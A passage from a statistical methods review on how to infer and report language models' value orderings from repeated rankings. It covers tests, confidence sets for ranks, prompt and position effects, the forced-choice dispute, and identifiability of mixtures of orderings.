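The twenty rankings therefore support placing honesty above both fairness and liberty, and care above liberty. These three comparisons form a partial order, meaning that some pairs remain undecided. Of the 24 full orders, five are consistent with it (HCFL, HCLF, HFCL, CHFL and CHLF). HCFL is still the best single estimate, but the tests don't rule out the other four.

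Here, a pair is undecided when twenty answers are too few to tell which value ranks higher. Li and colleagues instead estimate the partial order itself, so for them an undecided pair has no order, however much data we collect. In their simplest model, each answer is a random draw from the full orders that agree with the partial order.

If that model held for our partial order, honesty would rank above care in three fifths of answers, and care above fairness in four fifths. A pair that the partial order leaves unordered can therefore have a lopsided win rate, because the other values restrict where the two can appear in a ranking. With enough answers, the binomial test would put care above fairness, while the partial-order model would still leave them unordered. The simplest version of the model cannot produce FHCL or LFCH, both of which appear among the twenty answers, but Li and colleagues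 also describe versions that allow for noise.

### How many rankings are enough?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If honesty's true win rate over care is 0.70, twenty answers have only a 42% chance of giving p < 0.05. For 80% power at the 5% level, the approximate number of rankings for a true win rate p is

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

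The last column of the next table replaces 0.05 with 0.05/6, the strictest of Holm's thresholds for six pairs.

| True win rate | Rankings needed for one pair | Rankings needed at the strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.70 | 47 | 73 |
| 0.60 | 194 | 300 |
| 0.55 | About 780 | About 1,210 |

If a model ranks one value above another at a rate close to 0.5, it takes many rankings to distinguish a preference from noise. Halving the rate's distance from 0.5 roughly quadruples the number needed. Researchers should choose the number of runs in advance, because if they keep adding runs until p falls below 0.05, they will find a preference more than 5% of the time even when none exists.

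These figures assume independent answers, so repeats at temperature 0 don't count towards them. Running the same prompt more times doesn't reduce the variation between prompts.

Long lists require even more rankings. The 140 moral statements that Zheng and colleagues used make 9,730 pairs, so Holm's first threshold would be about 0.000005. Ten rankings that all agree on a pair give p = 0.002, so this method would require at least 19 unanimous rankings to establish a preference within any pair. A Plackett-Luce or Thurstonian model could work with fewer rankings because it also uses indirect comparisons, but its conclusions depend on its assumptions about how the win rates of different pairs are related.

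### Confidence sets for ranks

The pairwise results also limit where each value can rank. Its best possible rank is one more than the number of values shown to be above it. Its worst possible rank is the length of the list minus the number of values shown to be below it. In this list of four, no value is shown to be above honesty and two are shown to be below it, so honesty ranks first or second.

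| Value | Values shown to be above | Values shown to be below | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | None | Fairness, liberty | 1–2 |
| Care | None | Liberty | 1–3 |
| Fairness | Honesty | None | 2–4 |
| Liberty | Honesty, care | None | 3–4 |

The last column is a simultaneous 95% confidence set. If researchers repeated the procedure many times, all four true ranks would fall inside their sets at least 95% of the time. A value's true rank is one more than the number of values that would beat it by majority in an unlimited number of answers. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) shows that this coverage holds for any sample size and any number of ties, as long as the tests keep the chance of a false claim at or below 5%.

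A researcher interested in only one value can use a marginal confidence set, which covers that value alone, involves fewer tests and is often narrower. If the only question is which value comes first, the researcher can list every value whose set includes rank 1. In this example, those are honesty and care.

Bazylik and colleagues developed the method for surveys in which each person names one political party. To compare two parties, they apply a binomial test to only the people who chose one or the other. Among 234 respondents in Greater Melbourne, the method placed the Greens fourth, with no other rank in the 95% confidence set. Two bootstrap methods, also designed to allow for ties, gave a set from third to seventh.

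Treating our data in the same way shows how much information full rankings add. Honesty came first 13 times, care five times, and fairness and liberty once each. From these counts alone, the procedure would establish only that honesty ranks above fairness and liberty, and care could rank anywhere from first to fourth.

Confidence sets for ranks tend to widen as more items are ranked. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) ranked American commuting zones by social mobility. The confidence sets were small for the 50 most populous zones, but the ranking became much less informative when every zone was included.

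The top of a long list may still be reliable. Hall and Miller (2010), in *Modeling the variability of rankings*, found that the number of correct top ranks depends very little on the length of the list if the true scores follow something like a bell curve. A ranking of 140 values might therefore identify the first few correctly but give little information about the rest.

### The bootstrap and near-ties

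The bootstrap is a popular way to measure the uncertainty of a ranking, and Sana and colleagues used it to check their Mallows centre. If we resample the twenty answers, honesty beats care in 95% of the resamples, and Kemeny's method returns HCFL in at least 92%. That looks like much stronger evidence than the binomial tests gave.

Resampling in effect treats the observed 0.70 as honesty's true win rate over care. If the true rate were 0.50, a split of 14–6 or wider would still occur in 11.5% of sets. In each of those sets, the bootstrap would show at least 95% support for whichever value was ahead.

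Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, analyse this problem with five tied items. Each item's rank should have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. If one item's score is one standard error too high by chance and the others are exact, the bootstrap gives that item's rank a mean of 1.95 and a variance of 1.4.

Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw smaller resamples, which makes accidental leads less decisive. With resamples of seven answers instead of twenty, support for ranking honesty above care would fall from 95% to 87%. When they ranked 75 Australian schools by exam results, resamples about a third of the original size made the intervals 58% longer on average. But the theory requires resamples that are large yet only a small fraction of the data, which isn't possible with twenty answers.

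In simulations by Bazylik and colleagues, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true rank as little as 59.5% of the time. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap intervals for ranks altogether, because they are too short unless the items are far apart.

A safer version uses the bootstrap to find intervals for the differences between scores, then converts them into possible ranks by counting, as in the table above. *csranks* (2024) describes an R package that does this.

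### Posterior probabilities of an order

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability that honesty ranks above care, which is easier to interpret than a p-value but depends heavily on the analysis's assumptions. The Mallows fit gave HCFL a probability above 99.9%, but it assumed that every pair of neighbours is equally easy to separate. If we drop that assumption, use only the 14–6 result, and start with every win rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, the probability that honesty ranks above care is 96%.

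That calculation gives no probability to an exact tie. Suppose we instead give a tie a prior probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over all win rates. The same data then lead to these probabilities:

- Honesty ranks above care: 54%
- The two are tied: 44%
- Care ranks above honesty: 2%

An exact tie may be unrealistic, but it can represent all win rates too close to 0.5 to matter. Anyone who reports a posterior probability should state how the prior treated ties.

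Chandra and Xie (2025) also point out in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* that a 95% Bayesian set need not contain the true ranking 95% of the time in repeated use. With large samples, Bayesian and conventional intervals for quantities such as an average usually agree, but the theorem behind that agreement doesn't extend to ranks, which are whole numbers.

### Two newer methods

Chandra and Xie propose an alternative that works by simulating the noise. They treat the data as the product of the true scores and some unseen random numbers. If we knew those random numbers, we could work backwards to the true ranking. Since we don't, the method proceeds as follows:

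1. Define a region that contains the unseen random numbers with 95% probability.
2. For each possible set of numbers in the region, find the rankings that could have produced the data.
3. Keep every ranking that is possible for at least one set.

The final collection contains the true ranking with at least 95% probability for any sample size, provided the model is right and the noise distribution is known. The true scores may be very close but must not be equal. For longer lists, an optional step saves computation by discarding rankings that differ too much from the observed one, but this slightly weakens the guarantee.

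In an example that uses the Plackett-Luce model, Chandra and Xie compared their method with a bootstrap of score differences. The data came from people choosing their favourite from every possible set of three out of ten jokes.

| People | Choices | Average number of possible ranks per joke, new method | Average number of possible ranks per joke, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
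| 80 | 9,600 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Some of the narrowing in these sets may be unjustified. According to the paper, the Plackett-Luce version sorts the random numbers and gives each one its own 95% range. The chance that thousands of numbers all stay within their ranges is lower than 95%, so the general guarantee doesn't apply here. The simulations that checked the method's coverage used other models.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which the ranking changes with the prompt. It ranks language models by people's votes on their answers. Its version of the Bradley-Terry model gives each language model a baseline utility and adjusts it for features of the prompt, such as length or topic. It calculates intervals for the differences in utility on a given kind of prompt and leaves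 a pair undecided if the interval includes zero.

The 95% guarantee for each language model's set of possible ranks holds only as the number of comparisons grows without limit, and only if the utility model is correct, so it offers no assurance for twenty answers. Even with data drawn from about 140,000 votes, many ranks remained uncertain. For prompts tagged only as problem solving, eight of the ten language models could have ranked first. For prompts tagged only as specific, Grok-4's set contained only first place. The guarantee applies to each model's set separately, so readers can't be 95% confident that all ten sets are correct.

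In a smaller study of five models, the sets of possible ranks widened as prompts got longer. Beyond 1,127 tokens, any of the five could have held any rank. A study of values could use the same method to rank values instead of language models, with one model's choices in place of human votes. It would report a set of possible ranks for each value under each kind of prompt instead of one average order.

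### Showing indifference

A p-value of 0.115 doesn't show that the model is indifferent between honesty and care. The 95% interval for honesty's win rate runs from 0.46 to 0.88, so the data fit both a near-tie and a strong preference. The test may have had too little power to detect a preference.

In one study of human choices, whether preferences appeared stable depended heavily on the test. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people's choices between gambles reflect the same preferences as the values they put on them. A test using only the overall share of people who favoured the safer option under each method could rule out stable preferences in just 12% of 424 experiments. A second test on the same data, which linked each person's choices to that person's valuations and made stronger assumptions about the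 noise, rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of results. Some of those rejections could be due to the added assumptions, but the first test's failure to find a difference was clearly weak evidence of stability.

An equivalence test can provide positive evidence of indifference. The researcher first chooses a range of win rates around 0.5 that count as a tie, such as 0.45 to 0.55. The researcher then tests the hypothesis that the true rate is 0.45 or lower and the hypothesis that it is 0.55 or higher. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the rate lies between the limits. In practice, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls within them.

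Twenty answers are far too few to show that two options are tied. Even a 10–10 split has a 90% interval from about 0.32 to 0.68. If the interval must fall between 0.45 and 0.55, a perfectly even split would need about 270 answers to pass, and a model whose true rate was 0.50 would need about 850 to have an 80% chance of passing. Limits of 0.40 and 0.60 would reduce the 850 to about 210. Researchers should choose the limits before seeing the data, since wide enough limits can make almost any pair look tied.

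Passing the test shows only that the two values win about equally often. A model that switched between two firm but opposite orderings would also pass.

### What to report

A result is easiest to interpret if the paper reports the consensus ranking along with groups of values that can't be separated using the data. These groups may overlap. In the twenty-ranking example, honesty ranks above fairness, but neither can be separated from care. The groups are honesty and care, care and fairness, and fairness and liberty. Putting care in only one group would imply a distinction that the tests did not find. The paper should call values in the same group "unresolved" and reserve "tied" for pairs that pass an equivalence test.

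The paper should also report the set of possible ranks for each value and the win rate for each pair, with an interval. For honesty over care, the win rate would be 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.88. The paper should also state the number of runs, whether the researcher fixed it in advance, how many prompts the runs covered, and how the tests corrected for multiple comparisons. A pair that is still unresolved after 800 runs is probably close to even, but if it is unresolved after only twenty, the model could still have a strong preference.

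## Does the ordering come from the way the question is asked?

Repeating the same prompt does not remove a bias caused by how the question is asked. If always listing honesty first raised its win rate over care from 0.50 to 0.70, more runs would only estimate the 0.70 more precisely. With enough runs, every test in the previous section would wrongly indicate a real preference for honesty.

### Why more runs don't help

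To allow for artefacts, we can treat a prompt as one draw from the many wordings, list orders and labels that the researcher could have used. Each prompt has its own win rate, and these rates vary around an overall mean. With P prompts and R runs of each, the variance of the estimated mean is roughly

between-prompt variance/P + within-prompt variance/(PR)

Running each prompt more times shrinks only the second term. In a hypothetical example, honesty's mean win rate over care is 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between prompts. The between-prompt variance is then 0.0225, and the within-prompt variance is about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

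| Prompts | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.047 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.034 |

A researcher who ignored the differences between prompts would report a standard error of 0.014 for the 1,000 runs, about a tenth of the true figure. Messing (2026) simulated this kind of mistake in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. As the number of test items grew, conventional 95% intervals contained the true value less often, because they narrowed around the result of one set-up.

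Running 200 prompts once each gives the most precise mean in the table, but measuring how much of the variation comes from the prompts requires running each prompt more than once. Suppose five prompts are run ten times each, and honesty beats care in 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 of the ten answers. Most of the spread in win rates, from 0.5 to 0.9, could be sampling noise. Their variance is 0.025, and with ten runs per prompt, noise alone would give about 0.021. That leaves an estimated between-prompt variance of only 0.004, a standard deviation of 0.06. The mean of 0.70 is still uncertain because there are only five prompts, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.90.

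### How much do prompts matter in practice?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much twelve models' answers to ten questions from international values surveys varied between runs and between prompts. They ran one prompt ten times, then used thirty system prompts that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation between runs to the standard deviation between prompts, and divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that this noise exceeds the typical difference between models.

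The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. It depended heavily on the question, with a median of 0.00 for an index of autonomy and 1.38 for whether abortion is justifiable. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because, as the paper notes, adding two standard deviations gives an upper limit on their combined effect. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the comparison between prompts also used ordinary sampling, so the ratio includes some of the sampling noise twice.

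The ratio also measures differences between models, whereas a value ordering depends on differences between values within one model. In the twenty-ranking example, honesty's win rate over liberty is 0.95, so a change of wording that moved every win rate by 0.15 would leave honesty above liberty, but it could bring honesty and care almost level.

Abstract questions about values may be more sensitive to wording than concrete ones. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares five wordings for each of several tasks. The standard deviation across wordings averaged 9.3% of the mean for a values questionnaire and 2.5% for decisions in scenarios.

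Wording isn't always a major source of error. Messing analysed a benchmark in which three language models judged whether other models' answers were safe. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge for 43.8%, although another 12.4% came from differences in how the judges responded to the wording. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything the researcher might change, then focusing the main study's budget on the largest sources of variance.

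The method of scoring answers can also create a pattern. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) used an automatic classifier to score 12,933 answers about 20 brands as positive, neutral or negative. The answers came from three providers and covered eight languages and 15 prompts. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance in the scores, and the brand for 1.5%. Without the English answers, language accounted for 5.1%.

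The classifier scored 591 of the 1,620 English answers as negative, but only 77 of the 11,313 answers in other languages. English was the only one of the eight languages in the classifier's documented sentiment training, so the classifier may have treated English text differently. These figures describe sentiment about brands and can't be applied to values, but a study that uses a program to turn written answers into rankings could have the same problem.

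### Order, labels and answer words

Changing the order of the options can reverse a conclusion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examines how a model's agreement with an opinion changes with the mixture of opinions in its training texts. When the researchers reversed the options but kept the labels in ascending order, agreement changed in the opposite direction in most cases.

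*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models on 180 questions from global opinion surveys. The study reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and varied whether models were asked for the number or the full text of the answer. Such changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

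Averaging over both orders, as Wasson and colleagues did, preserves the direction of a preference but can hide its strength. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses a formula that shows why. The probability of choosing an option is

1/(1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the strength of the preference for that option, m is the pull of its position or label, and s sets how gradually the choice changes as the preference gets stronger. The sign before m is positive when the pull favours the option and negative when it works against it. If s is 1 and honesty's win rate over care would be 0.70 without any pull, the formula gives:

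| Pull (m) | Honesty in the favoured position | Honesty in the other position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

When the order of the options strongly affects a model's answers, a clear preference looks like a near-tie even if each order is used equally often. Researchers should therefore report the win rate for each order as well as the average.

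Balancing the order also leaves other effects in place. In a yes/no question, "yes" is a word, an option printed in a certain position, and a verdict on the proposition. Huang separated these by asking models whether they approved or opposed a course of action, printing "yes" first or second, and replacing the words with neutral labels such as A and B. The study collected 1.35 million answers on twenty moral dilemmas from ten recent models, some at several reasoning settings, and measured each effect on a scale from −1 to 1.

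Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91. A pull towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a pull towards the option printed last accounted for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a total bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. Changing the printed order can't expose this pull, because every version still has an affirmative answer.

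Position effects did not carry over reliably between formats either. For one Gemini model, the effect reversed between the yes/no questions and those with neutral labels. A correction estimated with one set of labels could therefore make the results worse with another.

Huang also tried two formats without a choice between labels. In the first, models gave each course of action a graded rating, across 24 versions with different scales and wordings. The spread between equivalent versions was 0.10 to 0.21, far below the largest biases in the yes/no answers. In the second, models wrote their decisions freely and a separate model classified them. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and the free-text results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. A researcher could likewise use ratings or free text to check a value ordering inferred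 from forced choices.

### The dispute over forced choice

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues suspected that this result depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of the eleven countries in the original analysis. They presented each pair in both orders, with three repeats at temperature 1. One version of the question had a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and the other had a four-point scale without it.

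GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale, so all eleven countries scored exactly 0.50. On the four-point scale, which has no neutral option, the scores formed a hierarchy. Only the answer scale changed between the two versions, so this is good evidence that the hierarchy depends on withholding a neutral answer.

It is weaker evidence about the size of the original effect, because the two studies asked and scored their questions differently.

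| | Mazeika and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Different numbers of lives | One life against one life |
| Possible answers | A or B | Four or five points, from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B |
| Score | Thurstonian utilities, converted into exchange rates between lives | Average rating, scaled from 0 to 1 |

An average rating can't show that a model would trade several lives in one country for one in another. The four-point result also finds a hierarchy, but it doesn't reproduce those exchange rates.

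Mazeika and colleagues addressed a related problem, that some models answer "A" to a question whichever option is listed first. They interpret this as the model expressing indifference when forced to choose. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging the two orders counts "always A" as an even split, and utilities fitted this way predicted held-out choices better across a wide range of models.

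The car example suggests that "always A" occurs when two options are close in value. But in Huang's formula, a model will usually answer "A" in both orders whenever its bias toward the label is clearly stronger than its preference, so the same behaviour could hide a weak preference. The better fit doesn't settle the matter, because averaging removes a pattern unrelated to the outcomes and should improve the fit whether "always A" expresses indifference or is simply a bias.

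Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar when the prompt changed. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered punctuation and spelling, rephrased the question, replaced A and B with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the question after long extracts of software code. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly in each test, which is good evidence that superficial changes did not alter the overall ordering. However, a correlation across very different outcomes depends mostly on the large gaps in utility, so it can stay high even if close outcomes change places. Every version also forced a choice, so we can't tell from these tests what allowing a neutral answer would have changed.

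In a later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues add a comparison with a simulated model that chose A or B at random. Fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices for GPT-4o and 50.3% for the random model. This rules out sampling noise as an explanation for the good fit, but a consistent artefact could still contribute to it.

The two groups' findings are compatible. GPT-4o may have a weak but regular tendency that decides its answer when it has to choose, and still answer "no preference" when that option is available. The forced choice is more relevant to a system that must pick one of two patients, and the five-point scale to a chatbot that can decline. The unanimous neutral answers are not necessarily truer, since training may have taught the model to respond that way to any question comparing nationalities.

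### Neutral answers are also sensitive to wording

The share of neutral answers varies widely with the neutral option offered. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), every model always chose "balanced" over options that favoured oneself or others, and the researchers switched to forced choice. But a model may prefer "balanced" as a compromise, so choosing it does not necessarily show indifference.

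By contrast, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models deciding which patient should receive a kidney rarely chose to flip a coin, and did so much less often than people. Some of the difference may arise because a coin flip determines who gets the kidney, while answering "no preference" commits the model to nothing. The wording of a neutral option therefore needs testing too.

The ordering also depends on how researchers treat neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues dropped them and ranked the values by the remaining choices. For Llama-3.1-405B, this raised the rank correlation with the model's forced choices in moral dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained. Dropping neutral answers may remove comparisons that contain little information,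 but researchers should report how many they dropped. They should also count "equal preference" separately from "depends", since a model that answers "depends" may have a firm preference in each case.

### Changing the task around the question

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* changes the task in which a question arises, whereas the checks above change the question's form. Five models chose between the same pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, and also with no task. They could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. The data set contains more than 1.2 million choices, with the options shown in both orders.

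In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts, using only choices that stayed the same when the options swapped places. The difference was significant in 37% of 300 tests, ranging from 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

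They ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.3-70B for other changes:

| What changed | Tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the usual threshold, about 5% of comparisons would show a significant difference by chance alone, so there is no sign of a temperature effect. Three paraphrase results are too few to establish an effect of paraphrasing. The effect of context is clear, but the percentages show only how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was.

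The second experiment gives a better idea of how much the ordering changes between contexts. The models chose between 50 outcomes, including lives saved, sums of money, animals saved and attempts to shut an AI down. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian model in each context. The rank correlation between contexts averaged 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

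These figures are compatible because most of the changes were among outcomes of similar utility. The average change was 2.5 places out of 50. Each outcome also had ten chances to change, one for each pair of contexts, and in a single comparison 21.9% of outcomes changed significantly. Orderings within a narrow topic were less stable. Among outcomes about human lives, the average correlation was 0.88, and for one model it fell to 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. A list of values is more like a narrow topic than like a list that runs from small gifts to nuclear war, so its ordering may also be less stable.

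Exchange rates between outcomes changed more across contexts than the order did. The researchers calculated these rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that gap would appear even if context had no effect, because five noisy estimates of the same ratio would still differ. Ratios also become extreme when an outcome's utility is close to zero. A claim about the order of two outcomes far apart in the ranking is therefore safer than a claim about how many of one a model would trade for the other.

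The question without a task was not a neutral baseline. Of the five contexts, only the Reddit post changed the order of outcomes more than the question without a task did. In the country experiment, all five models favoured richer countries more without a task than they did on average across contexts. An ordering inferred from questions without a task may therefore describe how a model answers such questions rather than its average behaviour.

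Such a change isn't necessarily an artefact, because a school essay and a Reddit post have different readers, and a model might reasonably write different things for them. The paper leaves open whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects. Either way, averaging over contexts could produce an ordering that the model doesn't follow in any of them.

### A procedure for testing an ordering

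For a short list of values, a researcher can guard against most of these problems as follows:

1. Shuffle the list, using all 24 orders if there are four values, and ask pairwise choices in both orders.
2. Leave out labels if possible. Otherwise, assign letters or numbers at random, independently of position, so that "A" is not always the first option.
3. Write about twenty wordings that ask the same question. Messing's method requires them to share the same task, answer format and level of reasoning. Asking which value matters most and asking which one a user would like to hear about are different questions.
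4. Run one version that forces a choice and another that allows "equally important" and "depends". Report the results separately.
5. Record every refusal and every answer that the software can't read, by prompt.
6. Treat the prompts as a random factor in the analysis.

Refusals can be mistaken for stable answers. In the study by Nguyen and Ahmad, Llama-3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all thirty prompts. They excluded these refusals because coding them as identical answers would have given the model a perfect consistency score. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can raise the noise ratio. They at first asked about "the role of God" because one model refused the survey's original wording about God's importance. The median noise ratio for that question was 1.45 with the new wording and 0.95 with the original.

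The simplest way to treat prompts as a random factor is to calculate the win rate for each wording and base the standard error on how much those rates vary. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole prompts, not single answers. Using twenty wordings in all 24 list orders produces 480 answers. In the invented case above, this design would give a standard error of about 0.04, small enough to distinguish a win rate of 0.70 from an even split.

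The researcher should also look at the results for each wording before relying on their mean. If honesty beats care under twelve wordings and loses under eight, by margins too large to be sampling noise, the mean will be near 0.5. This differs from the unresolved pairs in the previous section because more runs would only confirm that the order depends on the wording.

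## Do the rankings come from one ordering or several?

A language model may follow different orderings under different prompts, or switch between orderings even when the prompt stays the same. A mixture model describes this switching by assuming that each answer comes from one of several orderings, chosen at random according to their weights. Averaging these answers can produce a tie or a majority cycle that none of the orderings contains.

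A false tie is the simpler case. If half the answers are HCFL and half are CHFL, honesty's win rate over care is 0.50, even though every answer ranks one above the other. A model with no preference could also produce 0.50 if forced to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that forced choices alone cannot distinguish these cases if nothing links one choice to another. A better estimator would not help, because both explanations predict the same data.

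Two orderings can also average to a majority cycle, but only if at least one of them is noisy. Without noise, the majority follows the ordering with the larger weight on every pair where the two disagree. In the next table, a model uses a strict ordering ABC for 40% of its answers and a Bradley-Terry ordering CBA for the other 60%, with worths of 16 for C, 4 for B and 1 for A.

| Pair | Ordering ABC (40%) | Ordering CBA (60%) | Average |
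|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| A over C | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

Suppose the rankings come from a mix of two orderings, one that ranks A above B above C and another that reverses this. The second ordering has more weight, but its rankings are less consistent on neighbouring items than on A and C, so it determines the average result only for that pair. On average, A therefore beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

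Chawla and colleagues illustrate their theory with the orderings ABC and BCA. If a model switches between them, its choices on the three pairs can form a cycle when it compares A with B under the first ordering and A with C under the second. With equal weights and no noise, this happens a quarter of the time. But majorities over many answers cannot form a cycle, even with noise, as long as each ordering satisfies strong transitivity.

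### What full rankings add

Suppose one model ranks honesty, care, fairness and liberty as HCFL ten times and CHLF ten times, while another gives HCFL, HCLF, CHFL and CHLF five times each. Both models have the same pairwise win rates, since honesty ties with care, fairness ties with liberty, and honesty and care always beat the other two. But the first model has two orderings, and whenever it puts honesty first it also puts liberty last. In the second model, the order of the top two values is independent of the order of the bottom two, as it would be under a single ordering with two near-ties.

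Separate pairwise choices would lose this difference because two of them may come from different components of the mixture, a point Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*.

In the twenty-ranking example, five answers put care first. If they came from a second ordering, they might also rank the other values differently, but they don't appear to. Fairness ranks above liberty in four of those five answers (80%) and in 11 of the 14 that put honesty above care (79%). A second ordering may still exist, but it would differ from HCFL mainly in the order of the top two values, and ordinary noise would produce the same difference.

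The reversed answer, LFCH, is a better candidate for a second ordering. A mixture of two Mallows models, with 95% of the weight on HCFL and 5% on LFCH, raises the log-likelihood from −42.9 to −38.1. The second component exists only to explain one answer, though the gain looks large for two extra parameters. If we leave LFCH out of the fit, the second component disappears and the mixture predicts LFCH no better than a single Mallows model does. More answers to the same prompt would help distinguish the two models, because in 200 answers the mixture predicts about ten copies of LFCH, while the single model predicts fewer than one.

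Noisy orderings are harder to detect. Suppose a model uses HCFL and CHLF equally often, and each of the two contested pairs matches the chosen ordering 80% of the time. A researcher would need about 60 full rankings for an 80% chance of detecting the link between the top pair and the bottom pair. If they asked about each pair separately, they would see two ties however many answers they collected.

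### When the data can identify a mixture

Even unlimited data may not reveal the orderings. A mixture is identifiable if no other set of weights and worths, apart from a renumbering of the components, predicts exactly the same answers. Strict identifiability requires this for every possible set of weights and worths. Generic identifiability allows exceptions, as long as weights and worths drawn at random have zero probability of being an exception.

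For full rankings, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of k Plackett-Luce orderings is not strictly identifiable if the list has 2k − 1 items or fewer. The proof uses orderings in which all items but one have the same worth, so only that item's position carries information. A list of n items gives n − 1 independent position probabilities. The mixture has 2k − 1 unknowns, which are the item's worth in each of the k orderings and k − 1 weights, so a list with fewer than 2k items gives too few probabilities to determine them.

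The same paper proves that rankings of four values are enough to identify two orderings but not three. If someone explained the twenty rankings with HCFL, a care-first ordering and a reversed ordering, a different set of three might fit equally well. Longer lists reduce this risk, with generic identifiability holding for up to two orderings of six items and 24 orderings of ten. Zhao and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier study that found four voting blocs among Irish voters who ranked five candidates, since another set of blocs could have had the same likelihood.

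Pairwise choices contain less information than rankings. A mixture of two Bradley-Terry orderings of four values has seven unknowns (three worths in each ordering and one mixing weight), but four values give only six pairwise win rates, which is too few to determine them. Five values give ten win rates for nine unknowns, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the mixture is generically identifiable for five or more values.

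Strict identifiability still fails for pairs alone, as Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show. For two orderings, they prove that any of these richer sets of answers is enough:

- the top three items of the list, in order
- the top two items in order, together with pairwise choices
- rankings of four items at a time
- single choices from sets of two, three and four items

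According to Fang and colleagues, many questions about Bradley-Terry mixtures remain open. Researchers who fit more than two orderings to pairwise choices therefore have to check by simulation whether their method can recover those orderings.

### Fifty items and seven models

Chawla and colleagues fitted such mixtures to the choices of seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks had correct answers, and in these the models chose the city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the third task, they chose the funnier joke. In the fourth, they chose which person a runaway car should hit, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars. Randomly drawn letters labelled the options.

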